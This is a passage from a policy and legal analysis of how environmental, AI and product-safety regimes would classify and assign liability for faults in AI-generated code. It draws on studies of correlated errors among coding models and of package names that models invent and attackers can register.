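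In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave coding agents the same specification in 69 attempts, using combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed an entry test of 200 cases and were then tested on a million random inputs. More than half of the 48 never failed, but two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

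Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, but if the points lie nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can cover them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs written by models from several companies.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each one. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, are now somewhat out of date. The study also used only one specification, which has been public for decades, so the models may have learned the same wrong solution from their training data.

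*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered more tasks with weaker models, testing 12 mostly older or smaller ones, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on 224 programming problems. On average, 65.9% of the pairs of programs for a problem failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. For unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value, the figure was 71.8%. Faults like the missing conversion from pounds also appear only with less common inputs, so different programs may be more likely to share them.

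Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and that share fell to 24% when one model wrote all five programs. Rewording the request barely changed how often programs failed together.

#### Invented package names

Programmers usually download packages of ready-made code from public registries, and AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register one of these names and upload malicious code under it, so that anyone who follows the model's recommendation installs that code.

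Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers in April 2026 from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned did not exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. An earlier study of 16 models from 2023 and 2024 found that 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. Most invented names may therefore be specific to one model, but an attacker needs only the shared ones. A single malicious package published under one of the 104 shared names could reach the customers of four AI companies, if the registry allows the name.

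Attackers have made little use of this so far. Only about 1% of the invented names had an owner within six months, and publishing the names did not detectably speed up registration. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously belonged to malicious packages that the registries removed, and someone registered another with malicious code after the tests.

#### Legal questions, forecasts and reviews

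Errors are correlated outside programming too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of them, but the majority often outvoted it. So if a judge and both parties' lawyers rely on three different drafting tools, the tools' agreement on a rule may be weaker evidence that the rule is correct than it seems.

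The study of more than 350 models that Tan cites is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Errors coincided most among the more accurate models. All of these models are old by now, but if that pattern still holds, today's better models make fewer errors and have a larger proportion of them in common.

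Knight and Leveson showed that people share errors too, so the baseline for human work should not assume independent errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o and two rival models on 568 forecasting questions, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison is rough, the models are old, and forecasting is a different task from writing software. A similar comparison between AI-written and human-written software would be more useful, because it would show how much correlation the tools add.

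Companies often hope to avoid shared errors by having a model from a different developer check the work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why this may help less than expected. If two reviewers wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of faulty items, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)].

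Suppose one AI reviewer accepts 10% of faulty routines and another accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, 0.5% of faulty routines would get past both reviewers. That share would rise to about 2.2% if their errors had a correlation of 0.26, and to about 2.9% if the correlation were 0.36.

Those are the average correlations within and across model families that Gorbett and colleagues found in one set of tests on 15 downloadable models. They had the models judge true and false statements and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family reduced the share of false statements that both accepted from 9.8% to only 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A company that wants a second AI reviewer should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

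### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual example is hiring. If every employer screens applicants with the same system, anyone it misjudges is rejected everywhere, whereas that person would probably get a chance somewhere if employers used different systems.

Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and job descriptions. Each of 20 employers interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, so shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference.

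Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, who both worked on that study, have also argued that monoculture can benefit applicants on average, because about the same number of people are hired and those with several offers can choose the job they prefer. This argument doesn't apply to defective software. If every employer rejects the same applicant, someone else gets the job, but nobody gains when a shared fault disconnects a thousand solar parks.

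### The EU's tier for systemic risk

The EU AI Act has one tier that takes account of how widely a model's effects can spread. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model falls in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The count includes fine-tuning and the production of artificial training data, so a provider cannot stay below the threshold by dividing training into stages.

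The Commission can also place other models in the tier. One of the criteria is reach, which the Act presumes to be high if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But the main test is computing power, which is a better guide to what a model can do than to how many people use it. A small model behind a popular coding assistant could write far more of Europe's software than a larger model with few customers.

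Providers in this tier must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to things like health and safety. Finally, it must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", the series of companies that build on a model and on each other's products.

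A defect that an assistant repeats in the software of a thousand solar parks easily meets the second and third conditions. The first is harder to meet, because weaker models also write faulty code, and probably more of it. A regulator could reply that companies let only the most capable models write large amounts of important software. The finding that more accurate models share more of their errors also supports the regulator's case, because it links correlated errors to capability.

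The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Providers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The cyberattack risk concerns people who use a model to attack others, so it does not cover insecure code that a model writes for an honest customer.

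Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code directs them to consider major accidents and critical infrastructure, and it lists unreliable performance among the possible sources of risk. Ordinary, scattered defects in generated code are very unlikely to qualify. A defect that many critical systems share fits the wording much better, but the Code does not name shared defects. The provider makes the first judgement about whether to look for them and whether they count.

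The duty to report incidents may help after the fact. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers malfunctions of an AI system that lead "directly or indirectly" to a death or to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This could include a blackout that began with faulty generated code, but someone would first have to discover that an AI tool wrote the code.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, while models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models itself, order changes and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is unclear whether the Commission has formally used any of these powers, let alone over defects in generated code.

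## Screening rules compared

A full assessment is expensive, so regimes need a cheaper first step to decide which cases get one. Full assessments can also be too long for decision-makers to absorb. In *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024) cite an average of 700 pages for US environmental impact statements, although the rules limited most of them to 150. Statements for British offshore wind farms had reached almost 10,000 pages by 2013. A screening rule therefore needs to catch the harmful cases without requiring so many assessments that nobody reads the reports.

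### The EU's two lists of projects

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive sorts projects into two lists. Annex I projects always need an assessment. They include oil refineries, nuclear power stations, motorways and airports with a runway of at least 2,100 metres. Annex II projects, such as wind farms, shopping centres and car parks, need one only if they are likely to have significant effects. To decide this, member states can examine projects case by case, set thresholds, or do both.

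In a case-by-case examination, the developer describes the project and its likely effects. The authority normally has 90 days to decide and must give reasons. It considers the project's size and other characteristics, how sensitive the location is, and how likely, lasting and reversible the effects would be. Member states can exempt projects that are solely for defence or civil emergency response.

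The criteria include cumulation with other existing or approved projects. An authority might let a small wind farm on an empty plain go ahead without an assessment, but require one if four approved wind farms already surround the site and birds migrate across it. The criterion excludes projects that developers have only announced, so it is narrower than the 1978 US definition of cumulative impact, which included reasonably foreseeable actions. The effects of later use can also count, because the Directive covers indirect effects. The UK regulations in the Finch case implemented the Directive.

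Because cumulative effects count at screening, they can bring in projects of a type or size that would normally be exempt, as Nelson and Shirley point out. If the law mentions them only in its rules for the assessment itself, they add detail to studies that were going to happen anyway.

### Categorical exclusions in the United States

Each US federal agency does the opposite, listing categories of action that normally have no significant effect, such as routine maintenance or buying office equipment, and doesn't study them further. The agency that wants to act also decides whether its action fits a category. The system doesn't cover private projects that need no federal permit or money.

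An exclusion does not apply in extraordinary circumstances, meaning facts about a particular action that could make its effects significant. For example, replacing a drainage pipe under a road is normally harmless, but the agency may have to assess the replacement if an endangered fish spawns at the outlet. The exclusion still covers other pipe replacements.

The 1978 regulations excluded only categories of action that have no significant effect "individually or cumulatively". Congress's 2023 definition covers categories that "normally" have no significant effect and doesn't mention cumulative effects. Agencies may still treat cumulative effects as an extraordinary circumstance, but this now depends largely on their own procedures. The causation rules in *Seven County* determine whether later use counts.

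### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government screens its automated systems with the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Directive covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, or help officials make them. An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as refusing a visa. The Directive does not cover private companies, provincial governments or systems still in testing.

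The department that wants to use a system fills in the questionnaire before the system goes live and publishes the result. Its answers about risk produce a score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum:

| Score | Level | Typical effects |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | I | Little or no impact, brief and reversible |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible |
| 51–75% | III | High, lasting and hard to reverse |
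| 76–100% | IV | Very high, permanent and irreversible |

A second set of questions covers safeguards. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points there, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. At levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision. A system with a risk score of 55% would drop from level III to level II after the deduction, so this requirement would no longer apply.

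The questionnaire's result can reflect more facts than a list can, but it depends on departments describing their own projects honestly. The questionnaire also scores each system separately, so ten departments could each introduce a level I system that affects the same families, and no score would reflect the combined effect.

Later use counts if it is part of the decision. Suppose a department uses a coding assistant to write software that decides who gets a disability benefit, and the code leaves out an exception for carers. The department would have to assess the benefit software but not the assistant, because the assistant makes no decision about anyone.

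### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in the United States in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it drops the earlier law's mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Colorado therefore no longer screens systems to determine which ones need a full assessment. The new law's definitions determine who must disclose the use of a system and offer people a human review.

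The law covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The output must also materially influence a consequential decision in one of seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. Companies classify their own systems, and only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure and review duties.

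Developers must document a system's intended uses and known limitations. Deployers must notify people in advance and, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, explain the system's role in it. The affected person can correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, get a human review.

One of the many exemptions covers tools that an individual uses solely to "summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. The European Commission takes almost the opposite approach to courts, treating a tool that drafts judgments as high-risk even if a judge checks every word. Another exemption covers medical devices that the FDA oversees and any research and development by their manufacturers that the FDA oversees.

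#### Material influence

An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. In August 2026 the attorney general proposed two ways to apply this test, which the law firm blog Byte Back (2026) describes. The stricter one exempts an output only if it was a trivial factor, and considers whether the decision-maker saw the output before reaching a view. The other exempts any output that was not a substantial factor, and considers whether the decision-maker had the expertise and authority to decide from other evidence. Byte Back expects companies to find the second easier to satisfy.

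After a revised draft in October, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for a narrower presumption of material influence. California gives human involvement more weight. Its rules apply only if a business makes a significant decision without a human who understands the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the result (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

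#### Components and home-made software

Colorado's rules cover part of a decision system's supply chain. A company counts as a developer if it makes a component intended for such a system, unless someone builds the component in without the company's actual knowledge. The August draft would also require a company that builds another firm's covered system into its own product to pass on the original documentation. A general coding assistant is not part of this chain because its provider does not normally design it as a component of a decision system.

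Colorado's law may still cover the code an AI writes. The AI-written program that takes points off job applicants for gaps in employment probably isn't an AI system under the EU AI Act, but Colorado's definition requires only computation on personal data and lists scores among the possible outputs. An employer that used the program to rank applicants would have a deployer's duties, even if it had made the program only for its own use.

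These duties may not be enforceable on the first day. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* confirms that the office must adopt some of the rules before 1 January. But xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued over the 2024 law. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has 28 days from the formal rulemaking to file that request.

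### South Korea's high-impact AI

South Korea's AI law, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has a simpler structure than the EU's four tiers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) notes that most of the law's obligations apply to a single category, high-impact AI. A system is high-impact if it may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed area. The law lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, transport and school assessment, and lets the government add others by presidential decree, according to the English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

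An AI system is high-impact only if it operates in a listed area and poses a significant risk. In the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, the lawyer 이근우 (2026) contrasts a tool that corrects typing errors in CVs with one that ranks the applicants. Both operate in the listed area of hiring, but only the second in effect decides who fails. The ministry in charge considers how far and how severely the risk extends, how often it arises, what a malfunction would cause, and how much a human intervenes in practice. A manager's signature counts for little as human intervention if the manager simply copies the AI's ranking. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025), an earlier version of the guidelines also weighed a system's benefits and social acceptability.

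Before offering a system, the company must first review for itself whether it is high-impact, and it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT for confirmation if this is unclear. Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists the duties for a high-impact system, including a risk-management plan, a plan for explaining results, human supervision, and records kept for five years. These duties already apply, but the government has promised not to investigate or fine companies for at least a year except in very serious cases.

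The law regulates companies that supply AI or services based on it, and exempts those that only use them. 박 (2026) reported in November, in *AI 개발해 내부서만 쓰면 규제 제외?*, that a bank may therefore be exempt if it builds its own AI for loan decisions and never offers it to anyone else. In Colorado, the same bank would have a deployer's duties.

#### Developing a medical device

One entry on the Korean list is unusually relevant to harm through artifacts because it covers the "development and use of medical devices". That wording could include an AI system that engineers use to build an infusion pump, even though the system never becomes part of the pump. A code generator sold only to pump makers fits the entry well, and a mistake in a dosing routine it wrote would plainly endanger life.

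*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported in January that government officials understood high-impact AI to mean fully automated systems and thought no domestic service yet qualified. That interpretation would exclude a generator whose code goes through engineers and testers. However, the statute itself does not limit high-impact AI to fully automated systems. If the human's real involvement is what counts, an engineer's approval of code they haven't read is weak evidence against high-impact status.

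A general coding assistant is harder to classify. It is used in the listed area whenever a pump maker's engineers open it, but its provider must classify it before supplying it to anyone. Classifying it as high-impact because of one customer would bring back the problem of a tier that includes nearly every general tool.

### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It classifies the finished product, and who or what wrote the code makes no difference. The class depends on the product's core function:

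- Most products are in the default class, and the manufacturer can assess them itself.
- Class I of "important" products includes browsers, password managers and operating systems. The manufacturer can assess these itself if it follows recognised standards or certification schemes, and otherwise usually needs an outside body.
- Class II includes firewalls and the software that runs virtual machines. An outside assessment or a certificate is normally compulsory.
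- "Critical" products include smartcards and smart meter gateways. The Commission can make a European cybersecurity certificate compulsory for them.

The Act entered into force in December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The other main duties, including the security requirements, begin on 11 December 2027.

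The Act exempts medical devices, cars and certified aviation products, which have their own rules, and free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. It also excludes ordinary websites, unless they support the functions of a product. If a company sold the clinic's booking system as a phone app, it would have to protect the app against unauthorised access and would struggle to justify allowing unlimited password attempts. The order form on the bakery's website could have the same fault without falling under the Act.

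Later use affects a product's class mainly when lawmakers write the lists. They could put a type of product in a higher class because a failure might damage many other products. A manufacturer then finds its product's class by looking up its core function, not by counting how many other products depend on it. A higher-class component doesn't by itself raise the class of the whole product, so a news app with a built-in browser need not go through the procedure for browsers.

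### Three tools under seven regimes

This table applies the rules to a general coding assistant, a code generator sold only for writing infusion-pump software, and a tool that drafts judgments for judges. The results for the EU AI Act come from its rules on safety components and listed uses.

| Regime | General coding assistant | Infusion-pump code generator | Judgment-drafting tool |
|---|---|---|---|
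| EIA Directive | Outside: not a physical project | Outside: not a physical project | Outside: not a physical project |
| US categorical exclusions | Outside; a federal agency's purchase would probably be excluded | Outside; a federal agency's purchase would probably be excluded | Outside: courts are not agencies |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk | High-risk |
| Canada | Outside: makes no administrative decision | Outside: makes no administrative decision | Outside for courts; possibly covered in a federal tribunal |
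| Colorado | Outside: no consequential decision | Outside: no consequential decision | Probably outside |
| South Korea | Probably not high-impact | Possibly high-impact | Possibly high-impact |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Default class if sold as software; outside if only a cloud service | Default class if sold as software; outside if only a cloud service | Default class if sold as software; outside if only a cloud service |

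The results for the judgment-drafting tool are uncertain under Colorado's and South Korea's rules because both are loosely worded. Colorado's rule does not name courts, but a ruling on someone's benefits could count as a decision about public benefits. The result would then depend on the exemption for drafting tools, which refers to "human review of administrative processing" and may not cover a judge's work. South Korea's rule lists judgments and evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, with hiring and loans as examples. 이근우 argues that this open wording could also cover promotions and insurance, and a court ruling seems at least as serious.

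The Cyber Resilience Act is the only regime that clearly covers the coding tools, but it requires them to resist hackers, not to produce safe code. The pump generator could meet that requirement and still write dosing routines that treat pounds as kilograms.

### Decisions, products and activities

The Canadian and Colorado rules screen for decisions about people, as does much of the EU AI Act's list of sensitive uses, so coding tools fall outside them, while the judgment-drafting tool may be covered. Someone harmed by a decision can be identified and can ask for reasons or a review. A patient who receives an overdose has no decision to appeal, because nobody decided to double the dose.

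The Cyber Resilience Act starts from a product, like the part of the EU AI Act that deals with safety components. Product rules are better at catching faulty artifacts, since a defect in a finished app counts regardless of its origin. But each rule covers only certain defects in certain products. The infusion pump is exempt from the Cyber Resilience Act, and its missing unit conversion is not a security flaw anyway, so the defect has to be caught under medical-device law.

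Under environmental law, an authority starts with an activity and assesses its effects, including those that occur through other people's actions. If the release of a coding assistant counted as a project, an authority could consider what customers build with it and whether the same fault might appear in a thousand solar parks. Among the AI laws, South Korea's comes closest to this approach because its list includes developing medical devices as well as using them.

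The examples from earlier sections show how much the result depends on the artifact. Canada's questionnaire would cover the federal benefit software with a missing exception, and Colorado's law would cover the program that marks down job applicants, because both artifacts make or influence decisions. Both instruments would regulate the organisation that uses the artifact, and that organisation may not know that an AI tool chose its decision rule. The Cyber Resilience Act would probably cover the controllers in the thousand solar parks, but each manufacturer would assess its own product, and nobody would have to count how many controllers share a defect.

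### What lists gain and lose

Lists are useful because people can read them before they act. A developer planning an airport with a 2,500-metre runway knows at once that the airport needs an assessment, and so does every authority in the EU. Lists also take little effort to apply and leave less room for lobbying over individual cases.

South Korea's experience suggests that the more open a test is, the harder it is to use. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that companies were still confused about what counts as high-impact eight months after the country's law took effect. The government's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September, although the largest group reported, 212, concerned the separate duty to label AI-generated content. The Ministry of Science and ICT had revised its guidelines on high-impact AI on 29 January, a week after the law took effect (Digital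 Policy Alert, *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples*, 2026).

Lists handle unforeseen cases poorly. The EU's list of sensitive uses, for example, includes AI that selects job applicants but not AI that writes the selection software. Lists also give people a reason to stay just outside them, for instance by building a 2,090-metre runway. The Directive partly addresses this because smaller airports are still on the second list, and an authority can look at the facts.

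Lawmakers can extend a list, but only after someone notices the gap. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend the Korean law between 22 June and 3 August. One would add to the list AI that significantly influences how employers assign work and manage staff, which the present entry on hiring does not clearly cover. The South Korean government can also add areas by decree, whereas adding software development to the EU's list would take new legislation.

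### Is there an equivalent of extraordinary circumstances?

Several rules in AI law resemble the American exception, but none has the same effect. The EU AI Act exempts systems that perform minor tasks from its high-risk tier, unless they profile people. This profiling rule affects only systems whose use is on the Act's high-risk list, and coding assistance is not on it.

The closest match is the European Commission's power to place an individual general-purpose model in the systemic-risk tier. But the resulting duties cover the whole model, so using this power would be a clumsy response to one assistant that keeps leaving the same check out of medical software.

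Once an AI system is on the market, national authorities in the EU can investigate it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. They then check whether it meets the requirements the Act already places on it, but the Act places almost none on systems in the lowest tier. One of the Korean bills would go further by letting the state designate and manage individual models that threaten national security or public safety, but it had only just been introduced in August.

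A closer equivalent would place general coding assistants in a low tier by default and list the facts that would end that treatment. These could include advertising the assistant for medical devices, a request that plainly concerns a dosing routine, evidence that the assistant keeps repeating a dangerous fault, or heavy reliance on it by the operators of a single power grid. The provider would not need to predict every use, and most customers would notice no difference.

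It is unclear who would check whether the exception applies. A US agency knows what it plans to do, so it can look for endangered fish before it replaces the pipe. An AI provider may receive millions of requests a day and would have to detect the dangerous ones automatically, and perhaps only a power grid's operator can see that the grid depends on one assistant. The exception would therefore require several parties to report what they know, and a regulator with the power to act on those reports before an accident, but the EU AI Act gives authorities very little to enforce for a tool in the lowest tier.

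## Where the classification should attach: the tool, the artifact or the finished system

A regulator screening for harm through artifacts could classify the finished system, the tool that wrote part of it, the general-purpose model behind the tool, or the use of an artifact in a particular host system. All four options have supporters, though many of them are arguing about who should pay for harm rather than about risk tiers.

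### The finished system

The argument for classifying only the finished system is:

1. The danger of a fault depends on the host system. A dosing routine that can't convert pounds is harmless in a pump that accepts only kilograms.
2. The pump's manufacturer knows how nurses will use the pump and can test the routine in it. The coding assistant's provider usually can't.
3. Scrutiny should fall on whoever can see the danger and test for it.
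4. So the pump should have a risk tier, and the assistant should not.

Providers of coding tools in effect take this position in their contracts. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 terms of service and related documents for nine AI coding tools and found that they consistently leave responsibility for correctness with the user. OpenAI, for example, requires users to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Providers have an obvious interest in this arrangement. Treude considers it coherent when a person closely supervises the tool, but is less sure that it suits agents that make many changes with little supervision.

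However, the responsible person may be unable to find the fault. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, a January 2026 paper on AI and the law, warns that users could face disproportionate liability for security flaws they could not reasonably have detected. Oxford Political Review's *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) notes that the law holds developers responsible for AI-written code even if they never understood it. It also suggests that a company can respond by paying for human review or keeping such code out of the products it sells in the EU.

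This is a reasonable answer for the pump's manufacturer, which employs engineers and chose the tool, but a poor one for a clinic manager who used an assistant because nobody at the clinic can program. Even a careful manufacturer can't stop the assistant from giving the same faulty routine to the next customer.

### The tool

That last problem is the main reason to classify the tool:

1. A tool can repeat the same fault in the work of many customers.
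2. Each customer can correct only its own copy and may never hear about the others.
3. The provider can change the tool so that it stops making the mistake.
4. So the tool should have a risk tier of its own.

*When the Tool Breaks* (Austin Litle, Morris and Das, 2026) makes a similar argument about liability for legal research tools. In April 2026 a US appeals court removed a court-appointed lawyer from a case and denied the lawyer's fee, after the lawyer admitted that CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters AI tool, had invented quotations and misrepresented rulings. The client lost a lawyer mid-appeal, but nobody brought proceedings against Thomson Reuters. Austin Litle and colleagues would hold such vendors strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness, if they chose a design that can fabricate when a feasible alternative would not. A lawyer who failed to check the output would share the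 blame, but the vendor would remain liable.

Their argument suits a tool that a vendor sells to one profession and advertises as reliable. The same reasoning would put nearly all general coding assistants in the high tier. A supporter could reply that the tier should depend on what the provider sells the tool for, or that the provider's duties should cover only faults that recur. Either limit would make the position workable. But the remedy for legal tools, having software look up whether a quoted case exists, does not carry over easily to code, because no lookup can show which units a future pump will accept.

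### The general-purpose model

Many tools run on the same few models, so the argument can go one level deeper:

1. A fault in a model can reach every tool that runs on it.
2. The companies that build those tools often can't retrain the model.
3. The model's developer can.
4. So the model should carry the classification.

The EU AI Act partly does this through its tier for systemic risk. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance. Uuk said the European Commission began asking developers about their safety practices roughly three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August.

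Some members of the European Parliament want to go further and make developers pay for harm. The Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new law in a debate on 22 October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules.

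Much of this debate concerns agents that caused harm directly by breaking into other companies' systems. A law written for such cases might not cover a model that writes a faulty dosing routine for an honest customer.

A model's tier also gives little information about the tools that run on it. Two companies may build coding tools on the same model, but only one may add an instruction to write secure code, which helped some agents considerably in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The model's developer can argue that it should be responsible only for faults that appear across many tools, such as the invented package names that several models share. This is reasonable, but it leaves most faults in particular host systems to someone else.

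### The use

The fourth option is to classify what someone does with the artifact:

1. An artifact causes serious harm only if it is faulty, it enters a critical host system and nobody catches the fault.
2. The company that puts it there decides how carefully to check it.
3. So the duty should arise when an artifact enters a critical host system without independent verification.

EASA holds this position most clearly, in its approach to qualifying AI tools.

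This works only if the check is real. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how it could fail. An AI reviewer writes a confident but misleading security report, and a developer who trusts it too much approves the code. A human has formally checked the code, but after a security breach it would be hard to say who was responsible. The paper proposes a permanent record of which person authorised each AI assessment. This would help assign blame, but it wouldn't make the check more independent.

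The company also has to know which artifacts came from an AI tool. *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (2025) notes that an auditor may be unable to tell, and reports a suggestion to tag AI-written code when developers save it. Tags would help honest teams but not employers whose staff secretly use forbidden assistants. It is better to require verification of everything that enters a critical host system, whoever wrote it, as aviation already does.

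### How liability divides the responsibility

A risk tier puts duties on companies before anything goes wrong. Liability law decides who pays afterwards, and it can hold several companies responsible for the same injury. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and software counts as a product even if it runs on the provider's own servers. Member states must put the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), and it covers products that go on sale after that date.

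The pump's manufacturer is liable if a defect in the pump causes the overdose, whoever wrote the dosing routine. An injured patient could make two arguments that the coding assistant's provider is also liable.

#### The routine as a defective component

The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the product, and a component can be intangible. But under recital 13, "the mere source code of software" counts as information, to which product liability should not apply. According to the blog KI Codex, Raphael Brenner argued in a German law journal in 2024 that a developer who supplies source code to a manufacturer can still be liable for it as a component.

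Even if Brenner is right, a court might decide that the engineer made the routine and that the assistant was only a tool. The provider would also have a defence if the fault came from the manufacturer's design or instructions. The provider could use this defence if the engineer never mentioned pounds, but probably not if the request said that nurses could enter either unit.

#### The assistant as a defective product

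The second argument is more promising. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) considers when an online tool is a product and when it is a service. The Directive mostly excludes services. The paper tentatively suggests asking who chooses the software, decides when to run it, enters the prompts and is first to check the output. With a coding assistant, the engineer does all four, so the assistant would be a product.

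The Institute also distinguishes information that an AI system displays from information that it generates. If a system shows a user someone else's recipe for a skin treatment, and the recipe mistakenly lists eight hours instead of eight minutes, the system's provider is not liable for the mistake, but the provider can be liable if the system wrote the recipe itself. A dosing routine is also generated output. In a footnote, the Institute gives the example of an AI system that writes firmware (the software built into a device) that damages the device.

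The patient would still have to show that the assistant was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which does not mean less than perfect. But the provider could not escape liability just by warning that the assistant makes mistakes, because under the Directive a warning does not make a defective product safe.

Causation is harder, because an engineer chose to use the code. The Institute explains that national law decides such cases, so courts in two member states could disagree. If a court found that the assistant caused the overdose, the engineer's failure to test the routine would not reduce what the provider owed the patient. The provider's liability is therefore possible but far from certain. Liability is clearer when the AI itself is in the product. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* gives the example of a car driven by an AI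 model, where the model's developer would be liable alongside the carmaker.

#### Who pays in the end

Suppose a court awards the patient €300,000 and finds both companies liable. The patient can collect the whole sum from either, and that company can then seek a share from the other under national law. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes the patient.

Contracts still affect which company bears the loss. Treude found that JetBrains requires users to cover claims over their outputs, and that Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or what the customer paid, whichever is greater. A manufacturer would probably negotiate different terms, but similar clauses could leave it to pay the full €300,000.

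The Directive leaves out many harms that flow through artifacts. It does not compensate for privacy breaches or purely financial losses, so it would not help a bakery's customers whose data leaked through the login page, or someone who lost a benefit because of a faulty judgment. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes a similar gap in US tort law, which does not generally make developers pay for economic injuries from bad code.

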